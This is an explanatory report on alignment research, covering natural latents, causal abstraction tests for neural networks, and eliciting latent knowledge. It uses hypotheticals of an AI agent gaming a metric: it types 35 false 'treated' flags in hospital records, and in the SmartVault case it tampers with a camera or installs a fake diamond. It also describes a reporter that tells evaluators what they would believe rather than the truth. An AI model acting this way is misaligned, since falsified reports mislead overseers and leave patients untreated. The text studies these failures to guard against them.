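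The models don't have to learn from the same data, though. One commenter pointed out that AIs can learn from variables that mean little to people. The reply was that this is fine as long as the two models agree about the part of the world in question. The hospital's agent could have read every medical journal, and the guarantee about two columns of records would still hold if the reading didn't change its predictions for those columns.

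The two models also have to divide the world into the same observables. A commenter on an earlier mathematical post, also called *Natural Latents*, imagined taking a donut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same ratio of big donuts to small ones, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. That shared flavour ratio prevents the size ratio from being a natural latent over the three whole donuts. Another commenter suggested treating size and flavour as separate variables, but then noticed that almost any collection of unrelated objects has something in common if the variables can be chosen afterwards. A third suggestion was to define the variables by their location in space and time, since an agent's sensors are in particular places and each observation covers a small region. This works for a gas, but a hospital's records are already divided into columns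 chosen by whoever designed the database.

Exact natural latents are also rare. One exists only if the two observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines with certainty. Unless the observables are independent to begin with, some combinations of observations must therefore be impossible. In the infusion example, the pharmacy can say "yes" while the desk says "no", so only approximate natural latents exist.

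Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation may be hard to compute. An encrypted copy of the pharmacy's record determines whether the infusion went ahead just as well as the original does, because entropy doesn't measure how hard something is to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people and agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

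### Values that leave too little evidence

The only trace of a patient's pain during the night may be a remark to one nurse. If the nurse doesn't write it down, there aren't two observations that each reveal the pain, so the theorem doesn't apply. Likewise, the appointments table didn't contain two observations that each revealed whether patient 208 needed the nine o'clock appointment.

The hospital can improve matters by having the clinic record the purpose of each appointment in its own system as well as in the patient's file. The purpose then becomes approximately redundant. This is more useful than adding a single new column, provided the clerks don't just copy one record from the other.

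Group averages can be natural latents. A reader of the earlier *Natural Latents* objected that a statement like "women tend to be nicer than men" is about groups, so nobody can recover it from one man and one woman. The reply was that redundancy can apply to large samples instead. If removing any one person barely changes the averages, they still satisfy a weaker form of the redundancy condition. Similarly, a hospital's rate of late infusions could be a natural latent over two halves of the year, even though nobody can recover it from a single patient's record. But the staff also care whether a particular patient's infusion was late, and they can't learn that from an average.

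### Balls, dogs and monogamy

Most published examples of natural latents are gases, dice, trees and dogs. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, argues that this range is too narrow and that the explanations are too vague about how the mathematics applies to each example. The examples rarely include concepts like friendship and loyalty, which people worry about whether AIs will understand. The post proposes a standard list of cases for testing each new piece of theory, much as programmers run the same tests after every change. The list includes balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, a box of gas, dogs in general and a particular dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness.

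The post doesn't work through these cases, but some look much easier than others. Fido seems easy, since a good look at the dog on either Monday or Friday is enough to recognise it. Dogs in general are harder because seeing one dog shows how many legs dogs have but not how much they usually weigh. A wedding ring or a shared address alone leaves a lot of doubt about whether a couple is monogamous. Consciousness is harder still, since people don't agree on which observations would count as evidence of it.

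Particular things and general categories also need connecting. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. Each may be a natural latent over the parts of one object, but this doesn't explain why both are redness. The post proves a theorem prompted by this question but defers applying it to redness.

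Readers of *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested further cases, and two of them resemble the hospital's. One commenter suggested "chair". Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, and the commenter suspected that they share only the fact that one person can sit on them. "Duplicate booking" is similar, because two rows are duplicates if the patient gains nothing from the second visit, whatever the rows look like. The other suggestion was "honesty". An ant trap deceives ants, but people don't usually call it dishonest. Another commenter explained that "dishonest" includes a judgement that the behaviour is bad, as "pest" and "contamination" do. Calling an appointment "needed" may also include a value judgement. Two models could agree about everything that will happen to a patient without a blood test and still disagree about whether the test is needed.

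The author expects agents with different senses, experiences and goals to develop different concepts, but hopes that some are so useful that nearly all agents will acquire them.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

This hope is a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that very different minds in the same environment will come to use roughly the same concepts. The translation theorem doesn't prove this hypothesis. It assumes that one model has a natural latent and the other has a mediator, and doesn't show whether minds will learn such variables.

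Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons why models might learn natural latents. A system that predicts one thing from another but can pass on only a limited amount of information should tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system whose conclusions must hold even if any one input is lost should tend to track information that is redundant across its inputs. When a natural latent exists, it fits both descriptions, so both kinds of system should tend to learn it. Wentworth and Lorell also note that children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word.

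Gases provide the strongest theoretical case. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of the research, explains that every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds. An observer who starts with even slightly imperfect information can soon predict the gas only from its energy, volume and number of particles. This is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person, because it results from how gases behave. One former scientist who commented on the earlier *Natural Latents* thought it blindingly obvious that such variables exist, because scientists use them all the time, but found a proof of their uniqueness reassuring.

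It is much less clear that the argument extends to what people value. Chaos erases all information about the gas except a few conserved quantities, but nothing similar happens to appointments. One commenter on *The Plan* argued that love, humour and probably consciousness depend on how a mind is built, so they may be natural for humans but not for AIs. Another said the theory only explains some extremely simple cases a little better, and that looking for a formula for good concepts is like looking for a formula for a strong economy. A reader of a non-technical introduction, also titled *Natural Latents*, objected that the theory starts from the conclusion that dogs are things and works backwards, whereas thermodynamics started from puzzling observations about heat.

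Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to have a complete theory. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says everyday concepts such as cars and trees are probably more complicated structures built out of several natural latents. *The Plan* calls natural latents a major foothold and says the main work in 2025 was to look for the next one. The existing mathematics describes what information has to pass between parts of a system, but explains little about how a mind would represent that information or what laws relate the resulting variables.

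Two models can also converge for reasons largely unrelated to their environment. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that certain simplified neural networks, called deep linear networks, learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and learn from different data. Most of the equally good solutions don't have this property, so the agreement comes from the training method, stochastic gradient descent. They also identify at least six ways the agreement can break down. The proof is encouraging for people who want to translate between two similar networks, but a nurse's brain didn't learn by stochastic gradient descent. Experiments are needed to find out how far ordinary language models share people's categories.

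### Condensation and a repaired proof

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with cases like the donuts, where some observables have more in common than others. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), the theory allows a separate latent for every subset of the observables. For any group of observables, the entropies of all the latents that contribute to at least one member add up to at least the entropy of the group. A model is a perfect condensation if the sum equals the group's entropy for every group.

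Given enough donuts from each box, a good condensation would have one latent for the size ratio, shared by all three boxes, and another for the flavour ratio of the first two. If two models are perfect condensations of the same observables, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other, together with the latents that contribute to all the same observables and others too. The agreement between two natural latents is the special case in which one latent contributes to every observable. With imperfect condensations, information can leak into neighbouring concepts and the guarantee is weaker. The theory still assumes agreement at the start. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, both theories are attempts to show that reasoners who agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will also share more abstract concepts.

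Other recent work concerns the definition of redundancy. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples at the same temperature. The mirror and the person's skin give the same information about the temperature, but neither reveals its exact value. This makes the temperature a *stochastic* natural latent. The theorem in this section needs a *deterministic* one, whose value can be determined from either observable alone. In this example, that would be whether the temperature is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs.

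In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an attempted proof that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one with comparable errors. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in it. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this proof, but the flaw meant the theorem might apply to far fewer cases than hoped. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Harwood and Gillen still thought Wentworth and Lorell's claim was true. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

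They were right about the claim. In *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, Lorell (August 2026) announced a proof for any two finite observables, which he produced with help from language models and checked with the proof checker Lean. The proof shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Commenters used AI models to lower this bound to 698 and then 96, and one of them proved a version for any number of observables. Another result shows that the bound can't be lower than about 1.95.

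For the hospital, the errors for the infusion add up to about 0.12 bits under the stochastic definition. Multiplying that by the factor of 96 gives more than 11 bits, which is useless as a limit because uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact is never more than 1 bit. A factor of 2 would give 0.24 bits.

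## When a mapping stays true under the agent's own actions

The guarantee about natural latents applies to two models that predict the same records. But the hospital's agent also writes records, and a mapping that fits every past record can become false when the agent adds new ones.

Suppose nurses have treated 60 of a ward's 100 patients, and the records of those 60 are marked "treated". The manager's mapping takes the number of marked records as the number of patients treated, which has always been correct. The manager then tells the agent to raise this number, and the agent marks 35 more records. The mapping now gives a total of 95, but only 60 patients have been treated.

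More past data wouldn't have revealed the problem. Nurses had only ever set the flag after treating someone, so flags and treatments matched perfectly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind this, including imperfect correlation, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The ward's problem is the causal kind, since setting the flag doesn't cause the treatment that normally comes before it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in such cases, changing the proxy may do nothing for the goal.

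### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* consists of variables and equations. Each equation computes one variable from other variables or from factors outside the model. An *intervention* replaces some of the equations with fixed values and leaves the rest alone. The ward needs three variables for each patient *i*, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *T*ᵢ = *U*ᵢ. Whether nurses treat the patient depends on factors outside the model.
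- *F*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ. The record has the flag if they did.
- *B*ᵢ = 1 − *T*ᵢ. The patient is still in bed a week later if they didn't.

(The last equation assumes that the treatment always works and that nobody recovers without it.)

Treating patient 80 is the intervention do(*T*₈₀ = 1), which also changes the patient's record and gets them out of bed. Writing the flag is do(*F*₈₀ = 1), which removes the equation that made the record follow the treatment. The flag then appears whether or not anyone treated the patient, and *B*₈₀ doesn't change. People can normally learn something about a patient from finding the flag on their record, but not if they just typed it themselves.

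The modeler also chooses which interventions to include. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes a room with a window and two light bulbs, where nobody can reach the switch but somebody could remove a bulb. The only interventions in its model of the room are removing either bulb or both.

### Acting first or translating first

The manager uses a coarser model with only two variables: *N*, the number of patients treated, and *M* = 100 − *N*, the number still in bed a week later. A rule τ (tau) translates states of the detailed model into states of this one. The manager's τ counts flags to get *N* and occupied beds to get *M*.

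*Causal abstraction* requires that two routes lead to the same answer. One is to intervene in the detailed model and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention and apply it to the coarse model. In symbols,

τ(*P*[do(*i*)]) = *Q*[do(ω(*i*))] for every *i* in *I*

*I* is the set of interventions under consideration, and *i* is one of them. *P*[do(*i*)] gives the probabilities of the detailed model's states after *i*, and τ turns them into probabilities of coarse states. On the right, ω (omega) translates *i* into a coarse intervention, and *Q*[do(ω(*i*))] gives the coarse model's probabilities after it. Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model that meets this condition an *exact transformation* of the detailed one. They also require that every coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart, and that if one intervention adds to another, its translation adds to the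 other's translation.

Nothing in the ward is random once nurses have chosen the first 60 patients, so each side reduces to a pair of numbers.

| What the agent does | Act, then translate (left side) | Translate, then act (right side) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 treated, 40 in bed | 60 treated, 40 in bed |
| Gets 35 more patients treated | 95 treated, 5 in bed | 95 treated, 5 in bed |
| Writes 35 more flags | 95 treated, 40 in bed | 60 treated, 40 in bed |

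In the last row, ω translates the writing as doing nothing, because typing a flag doesn't treat anyone. The error is on the left side, because τ counts flags. The manager could instead translate the writing as do(*N* = 95), but then the right side would predict 5 patients in bed when there are 40.

The translation do(*N* = 95, *M* = 40) would make the two sides agree. It would mean that the agent treated 35 patients and also kept 35 people in bed. Nobody would accept this, but the condition as written allows it.

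### Tightening the definition

Rubenstein and colleagues use total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, as an example of a bad coarse variable. According to the medical consensus they cite, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Some researchers who changed patients' total cholesterol through diet found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects, so raising it has no single effect. Raising the number of flags is ambiguous in the same way, because the agent can do it by arranging treatment or by typing.

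Sums and averages can still work as coarse variables. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging is exact in a simple linear model if every detailed cause has the same total effect, a condition LDL and HDL do not meet. They add that their examples would stop being exact if more interventions were allowed.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found this definition too permissive. If nobody can intervene and only one situation can occur, any two models, even unrelated ones, are exact transformations of each other. The ward was close to this case before the agent arrived, because nobody had ever typed a flag without treating a patient.

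Another of their examples has two yes-or-no variables, such as a treatment and its flag. In the first model the flag copies the treatment, and in the second the two are unrelated. Suppose the only intervention allowed in the first model is to set the treatment, and the only one allowed in the second is to set both variables to the same value. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, because ω can pair the two interventions. If an agent always set the treatment and the flag to the same value, we could never tell from its actions which model was right.

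Beckers and Halpern remedy this by deriving ω from τ instead of choosing it separately. An intervention fixes some variables and leaves the others free. Its translation must be the coarse intervention that leaves the corresponding coarse states possible. If no such coarse intervention exists, the original intervention has no translation. Suppose the agent fixes all 100 flags, 95 of them as "treated". With the manager's τ, this settles *N* but leaves *M* free, so its translation is do(*N* = 95). The coarse model then predicts 5 patients in bed, and the mapping fails. The contrived translation that also set *M* to 40 is no longer allowed. If τ counted the treatments themselves, the mapping would hold for both treating and typing.

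Beckers and Halpern expect *constructive abstraction* to be the most useful version in practice. It also requires each coarse variable to summarise its own separate group of detailed variables.

### Testing what a neural network computes

Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied these definitions to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The detailed model is the network, with its neurons as variables, and the coarse model is an algorithm that researchers think the network carries out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) brought many methods for interpreting networks into the same framework.

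A typical test uses a task with two pairs of items. The network should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A plausible algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and compares the results. To find out whether some part of the network holds the result for the left pair, researchers use an *interchange intervention*:

1. They run the network on A A B C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no".
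2. They run it on D E F F, where the left pair doesn't match, and save the activations of the part they are testing.
3. They run A A B C again, but insert the saved activations. If this part holds the result for the left pair, the network should now treat both pairs as mismatched and answer "yes".

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. A perfect score means the two agree on every swap the researchers tried.

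Neurons rarely divide into one group per concept. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger and colleagues found no group of neurons that held the result for a pair, but they found the result after rotating the space of a layer's activations. They used gradient descent to search for the rotation that made the swaps work. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits Wu and colleagues with extending this search to large language models in 2023.

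### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a simple translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. They proved that it is then possible to match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
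2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm its own group.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

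Roughly, the theorem is true because every layer preserves the whole input. A complicated enough translation can recover that input, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The manager who claimed that the agent had treated 35 patients and kept 35 people in bed did something similar by choosing ω to fit the result.

The theorem shows only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn translations from data, using reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs, they reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network with random weights. They then tried Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences where two people find something and one gives it to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn this task, while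 those with 160 million and 410 million do. With random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm 100% of the time. The models with random weights don't solve the task and so violate the fifth assumption, which makes the result more worrying than the theorem alone.

But accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested the translations on names not used in training. In the task with pairs, accuracy for one algorithm, which only copies the first item, stayed at about 50% even with the complicated translations.

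The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made related arguments about simple theories of when a physical system carries out a computation. Many people expected causal conditions to block those arguments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version, which causal conditions do not block.

### Restricting the translation

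An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only simple translations. Most researchers already use linear translations, which the theorem doesn't cover. With the largest Pythia model, linear translations matched the algorithm well only after the model had learned the task, as they should.

Linear translations can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis that a language model picks a singular verb after "the man" and a plural one after "the woman", which is false of any competent model of English. But a model's activations may have one direction that separates men from women and another that pushes the next verb towards the plural. A linear translation can combine the two into one variable, and swapping that variable changes the verb as if gender controlled it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a variable in a one-billion-parameter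 Pythia model, using a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

Researchers might well believe Sutter and colleagues' other main example, in which a model that adds 27 and 64 has a variable for carrying the one. If it does, replacing that variable's value with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a variable in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that behaves this way. But when they removed the two dimensions of activations that contained it, accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence rather than proof that the model doesn't use the variable, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They could also link the same signal to adding numbers other than ten. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a translation to be faithful.

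*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) keeps some of a network's activations and reads them off directly instead of learning a translation, so no flexible function can compute the algorithm in the network's place. This seems safer, but it can miss an algorithm whose variables are spread across many neurons. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that the standard test requires researchers to propose a complete algorithm before they have studied the model.

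*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* is more permissive. It accepts that the network carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense even under a bizarre translation, because researchers can still use the translation to control the network. But people usually also want to predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. The failure on new names suggests that testing translations on new cases can expose at least some bogus ones. The test is also easy to run, since researchers only have to hold back some cases.

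The hospital has one advantage over these researchers because its staff write down τ before they see the agent's results, and nobody adjusts it afterward to make the numbers agree. They would lose this advantage if they trained a complicated program to read "treated" from the agent's activations.

### Every action the agent can take

Beckers and Halpern suggest that the set *I* might contain the interventions "under our control". For a mapping used to judge an agent, *I* should contain the interventions under the agent's control. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also evaluates a mapping over a stated set of environments, which would matter to the hospital if nurses on another ward used the flag differently.

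Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, measured how much the choice of interventions can matter. Their detailed model was a simulated epidemic on a grid of people, and τ counted how many were susceptible, infected or recovered. They trained coarse models to predict these counts, some on runs without lockdowns and others on a mixture that included them. The errors for the best of three designs were as follows, in the paper's units:

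| Training runs | Error on tests without lockdowns | Error on tests that included lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Without lockdowns | 2.52 | 18.47 |
| Including lockdowns | 3.59 | 3.35 |

Someone who tested only on runs without lockdowns would have picked the wrong model. In one example, that model predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, but the lockdown reduced them.

Dyer and colleagues score a coarse model by its average error over interventions, and they warn that a low average can hide a large error for a single intervention. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt, uses the worst-case error instead, which is better for judging an agent. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible actions, and the manager's mapping is exact for 999 of them but overstates the count by 35 patients for the other. The average error is only 0.035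 patients, but an agent told to raise the count has a reason to find that one action.

So the hospital has to list what the agent can change and check the mapping against each item and against combinations of them. If the agent can write flags, a count of flags is no use for judging it. A count from the infusion pumps' logs may be useful, provided the agent can raise it only by getting patients treated. The list has to include what the agent is able to do, even if its instructions don't allow it. For example, the founder of PocketOS didn't know that a token made for managing web domains could also delete the company's data. An agent that can send messages can also act through other people, for instance by asking a clerk to "correct" 35 records.

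If the list is too long to check, a nurse can visit some of the 95 patients whose records say "treated". Since 35 of them weren't, five visits to patients chosen at random have a 91% chance of finding at least one untreated patient, and ten visits have a chance of over 99%. The nurse should choose whom to visit after the agent has finished, because an agent that knew the ten names in advance could get those patients treated and just type "treated" for everyone else.

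## Training a model to report what it knows about outcomes

A nurse can check whether a record is true by visiting the patient, but only after the agent has acted, so it would be better to ask the agent beforehand. An agent that plans well has to predict the effects of its plans, so its model may already represent the fact that patient 208 will miss a blood test. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts honestly, including ones its evaluators can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation.

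### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robber, so an AI operates them. The AI's main component is a *predictor*, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos get high scores from that model.

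This search may find actions that keep the diamond safe, but it may also find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the videos can look identical. The hospital manager's dashboard has the same weakness, since the agent can lower the count of overdue infusions by marking them "completed". More cameras would help, but the search would then favour actions that look safe on all of them, and Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on an arms race with one's own AI.

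The predictor's computation should distinguish the two cases. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber has tampered with it, its computation must represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the same computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The hospital's staff might ask "Will patient 208 get the infusion on Tuesday?"

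The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for everyone to notice. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when the tampering is too clever for people to see.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes depend on which, and probabilities for each node given the ones it depends on. The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, whose value is what is there. The person's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

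A *direct translator* is a reporter that computes the person's nodes from the predictor's nodes. It searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then reports which of the person's categories that location belongs to. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | Is the diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in the training data |
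|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft | No | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind a perfect fake image | No | "No" | "Yes" | None, because people can't label it reliably |

Training adjusts the reporter to lower its *loss*, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss, and the data gives no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other.

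Errors in human labels can make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases, but one theft fools them and they label the diamond safe. The human simulator reproduces their mistake and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 999. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and assume perfect labels, because it is hard enough to make training favour the direct translator when both match every label.

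"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a world where it would produce a bad reporter. That world has to be possible but needn't be likely, since the aim is a strategy that works however training shapes the model. The failure must also be clear-cut, meaning that the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. "Did the patient get the infusion?" would usually be concrete enough, but "Did the patient need the appointment?" might not be.

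### Richer training data

One way to favour the direct translator is to collect labels from somebody who knows more than the camera shows. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. A viewer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this viewer will give the wrong answer.

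But a reporter that simulates a more careful viewer, who checks all 100 flaws, will match every label and still fail if the SmartVault exploits a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that people could keep up, even if the assistants were honest. Training selected the predictor's Bayes net only for how well it predicts, so people may not be able to understand it. Teaching them everything in it could take much more computation than training the predictor did. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

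A more speculative strategy, called imitative generalization, searches directly for the changes to people's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions. People would adopt the best net it finds and use it to label harder cases. But that net may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, in which case people could use it to predict the video very well but not to label anything else.

This is *ontology mismatch*, in which the model and the person describe the world with different variables. It resembles the diamond maximiser's problem, except that people now have to find the diamond in a model that isn't their own. Christiano and colleagues expect the mismatch to be less tidy than the one between atoms and solid objects. They worry more about models that do some of their computation in ways that have no short explanation.

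They think people might recognise the right translation if they saw it, as a person given the code for a simulation of our universe might eventually find the planets in it. But they couldn't describe a general procedure for recognising it, and without one they can't use that recognition as a training signal.

### Penalties and consistency checks

If the two reporters fit the training data equally well, adding a penalty to the loss might separate them. Training would then favour the reporter with the smaller penalty.

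A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator over the human simulator only if the predictor's concepts are close enough to the person's. The human simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, so its size depends only on that model. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe. The direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, which might take 10,000 bits if the predictor represents solid objects. If the predictor represents molecules, atoms or fields instead, the definitions get longer with each step away from human concepts, and may eventually exceed a million bits, making the human simulator the simpler reporter.

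Penalising computation time runs into a similar problem. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, even a simple translation may have to examine many of them. This penalty is more promising, though, because the direct translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own, some of which could be very slow. Christiano and colleagues caution that the training questions may not require any slow inference. A question about an encrypted message would be hard enough, but both reporters might fail to answer it. They leave open whether somebody could design a dataset that gives the direct translator a large enough advantage.

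The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes, so another penalty targets reporters that rely on late steps in the computation. An honest reporter could stop as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone. But sometimes the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a robber might first fix the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and decide later whether to steal it. A reporter that stops once the predictor has established that people *will believe* the diamond is safe can answer "yes" before the robber decides.

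The human simulator also works with any predictor that produces a video, whereas a translator works only with the predictor it was made for. Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors would therefore count against the human simulator. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor, simulating a person when attached to that predictor, and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. The description would be short if the predictor follows from a few simple laws, as a simulation of physics might.

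Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across cases. Suppose the agent's actions are almost identical on two wards, but a nurse on only one ward would notice that the pumps' logs don't match the records. If the reporter reports that patients went untreated on that ward but were treated on the other, people have reason to suspect that it reports only what they could discover. A bad reporter could learn to pass these checks by making its answers consistent wherever people might compare them. This may again take less work than translation if the predictor is large enough, because the work depends mostly on the checks rather than on the predictor's size. Christiano and colleagues think this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still work.

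These counterexamples show that none of the strategies is guaranteed to work where the predictor's concepts differ most from people's. They don't show that a realistic model would become a human simulator. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Whether a solution would prove too much

In 2022, some readers of the ELK report approached the problem from the other end. They supposed that somebody had solved it and asked what would follow. Their argument has three premises:

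1. The question has a true answer, "yes" or "no", in every case under consideration.
2. Given correct labels for a set of easy cases, the method produces a reporter that says "yes" in at least one case outside the set. It can do this again each time the set grows.
3. The reporter is *conservative*, meaning that it never says "yes" when the true answer is "no".

Because of the third premise, people can trust every new "yes" and add that case to the labelled set. They can then train another reporter on the larger set and repeat. The process stops only when no "yes" cases remain, at which point the reporters together answer the question correctly in every case.

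The readers found this hard to believe. Suppose a reporter is trained to answer whether a dog is healthy after surgery, using labels only from ordinary operations. A robot surgeon then turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond, however, is as good as the original. To treat these cases differently, the reporter would have to learn what people want from dogs and diamonds, and it is unclear how labels from ordinary operations could teach it that. The readers hoped to turn this puzzle into a proof that no such method exists, but they found no formal contradiction.

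Several commenters objected to the first premise. They argued that ELK concerns only clear-cut questions, so a reporter could answer "unclear" about the mirrored dog, and a planner could avoid any plan that gets this answer. One commenter noticed that the argument starts from questions with objective answers but draws a conclusion about questions whose meaning depends on what people value. The reply was that a reporter also has to identify which cases are unclear. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and nothing in the geometry explains why mirroring it is different. This is a real difficulty for "healthy" but less of one for the hospital's question about the infusion, because the staff would be satisfied with a reporter that answered "unclear" when a patient got half a dose.

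The second premise is much stronger than it looks. A method could generalise from the first set of easy cases and then stop, perhaps after exhausting the cases that follow fairly directly from the labels. Even a method that never stopped could miss some cases, just as you could list even numbers forever without reaching an odd one. The readers defended the premise by pointing out that a method that didn't generalise at all could just memorise its labels. But a method could do much more than memorise and still not answer everything, and the readers acknowledged that they hadn't shown the process would converge.

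The third premise allows no errors. If each round has a 1% chance of admitting a false "yes", the chance of 100 rounds without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and later reporters will learn from that false answer. The readers suspected, but didn't prove, that a weaker guarantee would lead to the same result. A reporter that was very reliable near its training cases and less reliable further away would be useful to a hospital, even though nobody could repeat the process far enough to get an oracle from it.

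### What feedback can't guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove an impossibility result using causal influence diagrams, which are causal models that also have nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. One diagram describes the real environment, and another describes the agent's beliefs about it.

Suppose somebody asks about a variable *Y*, and the agent answers *y* after observing *o*. The answer is *truthful* if *Y* really equals *y*. It is *honest* if no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model, *A*:

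P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′

A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally give a decision that is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to determine the answer. Rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones, provided the developers could tell which answers were true.

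They often can't, so Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, which forms its own best guess about *Y* and rewards the agent for giving the same answer. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess. It generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator could be a program rather than a person.

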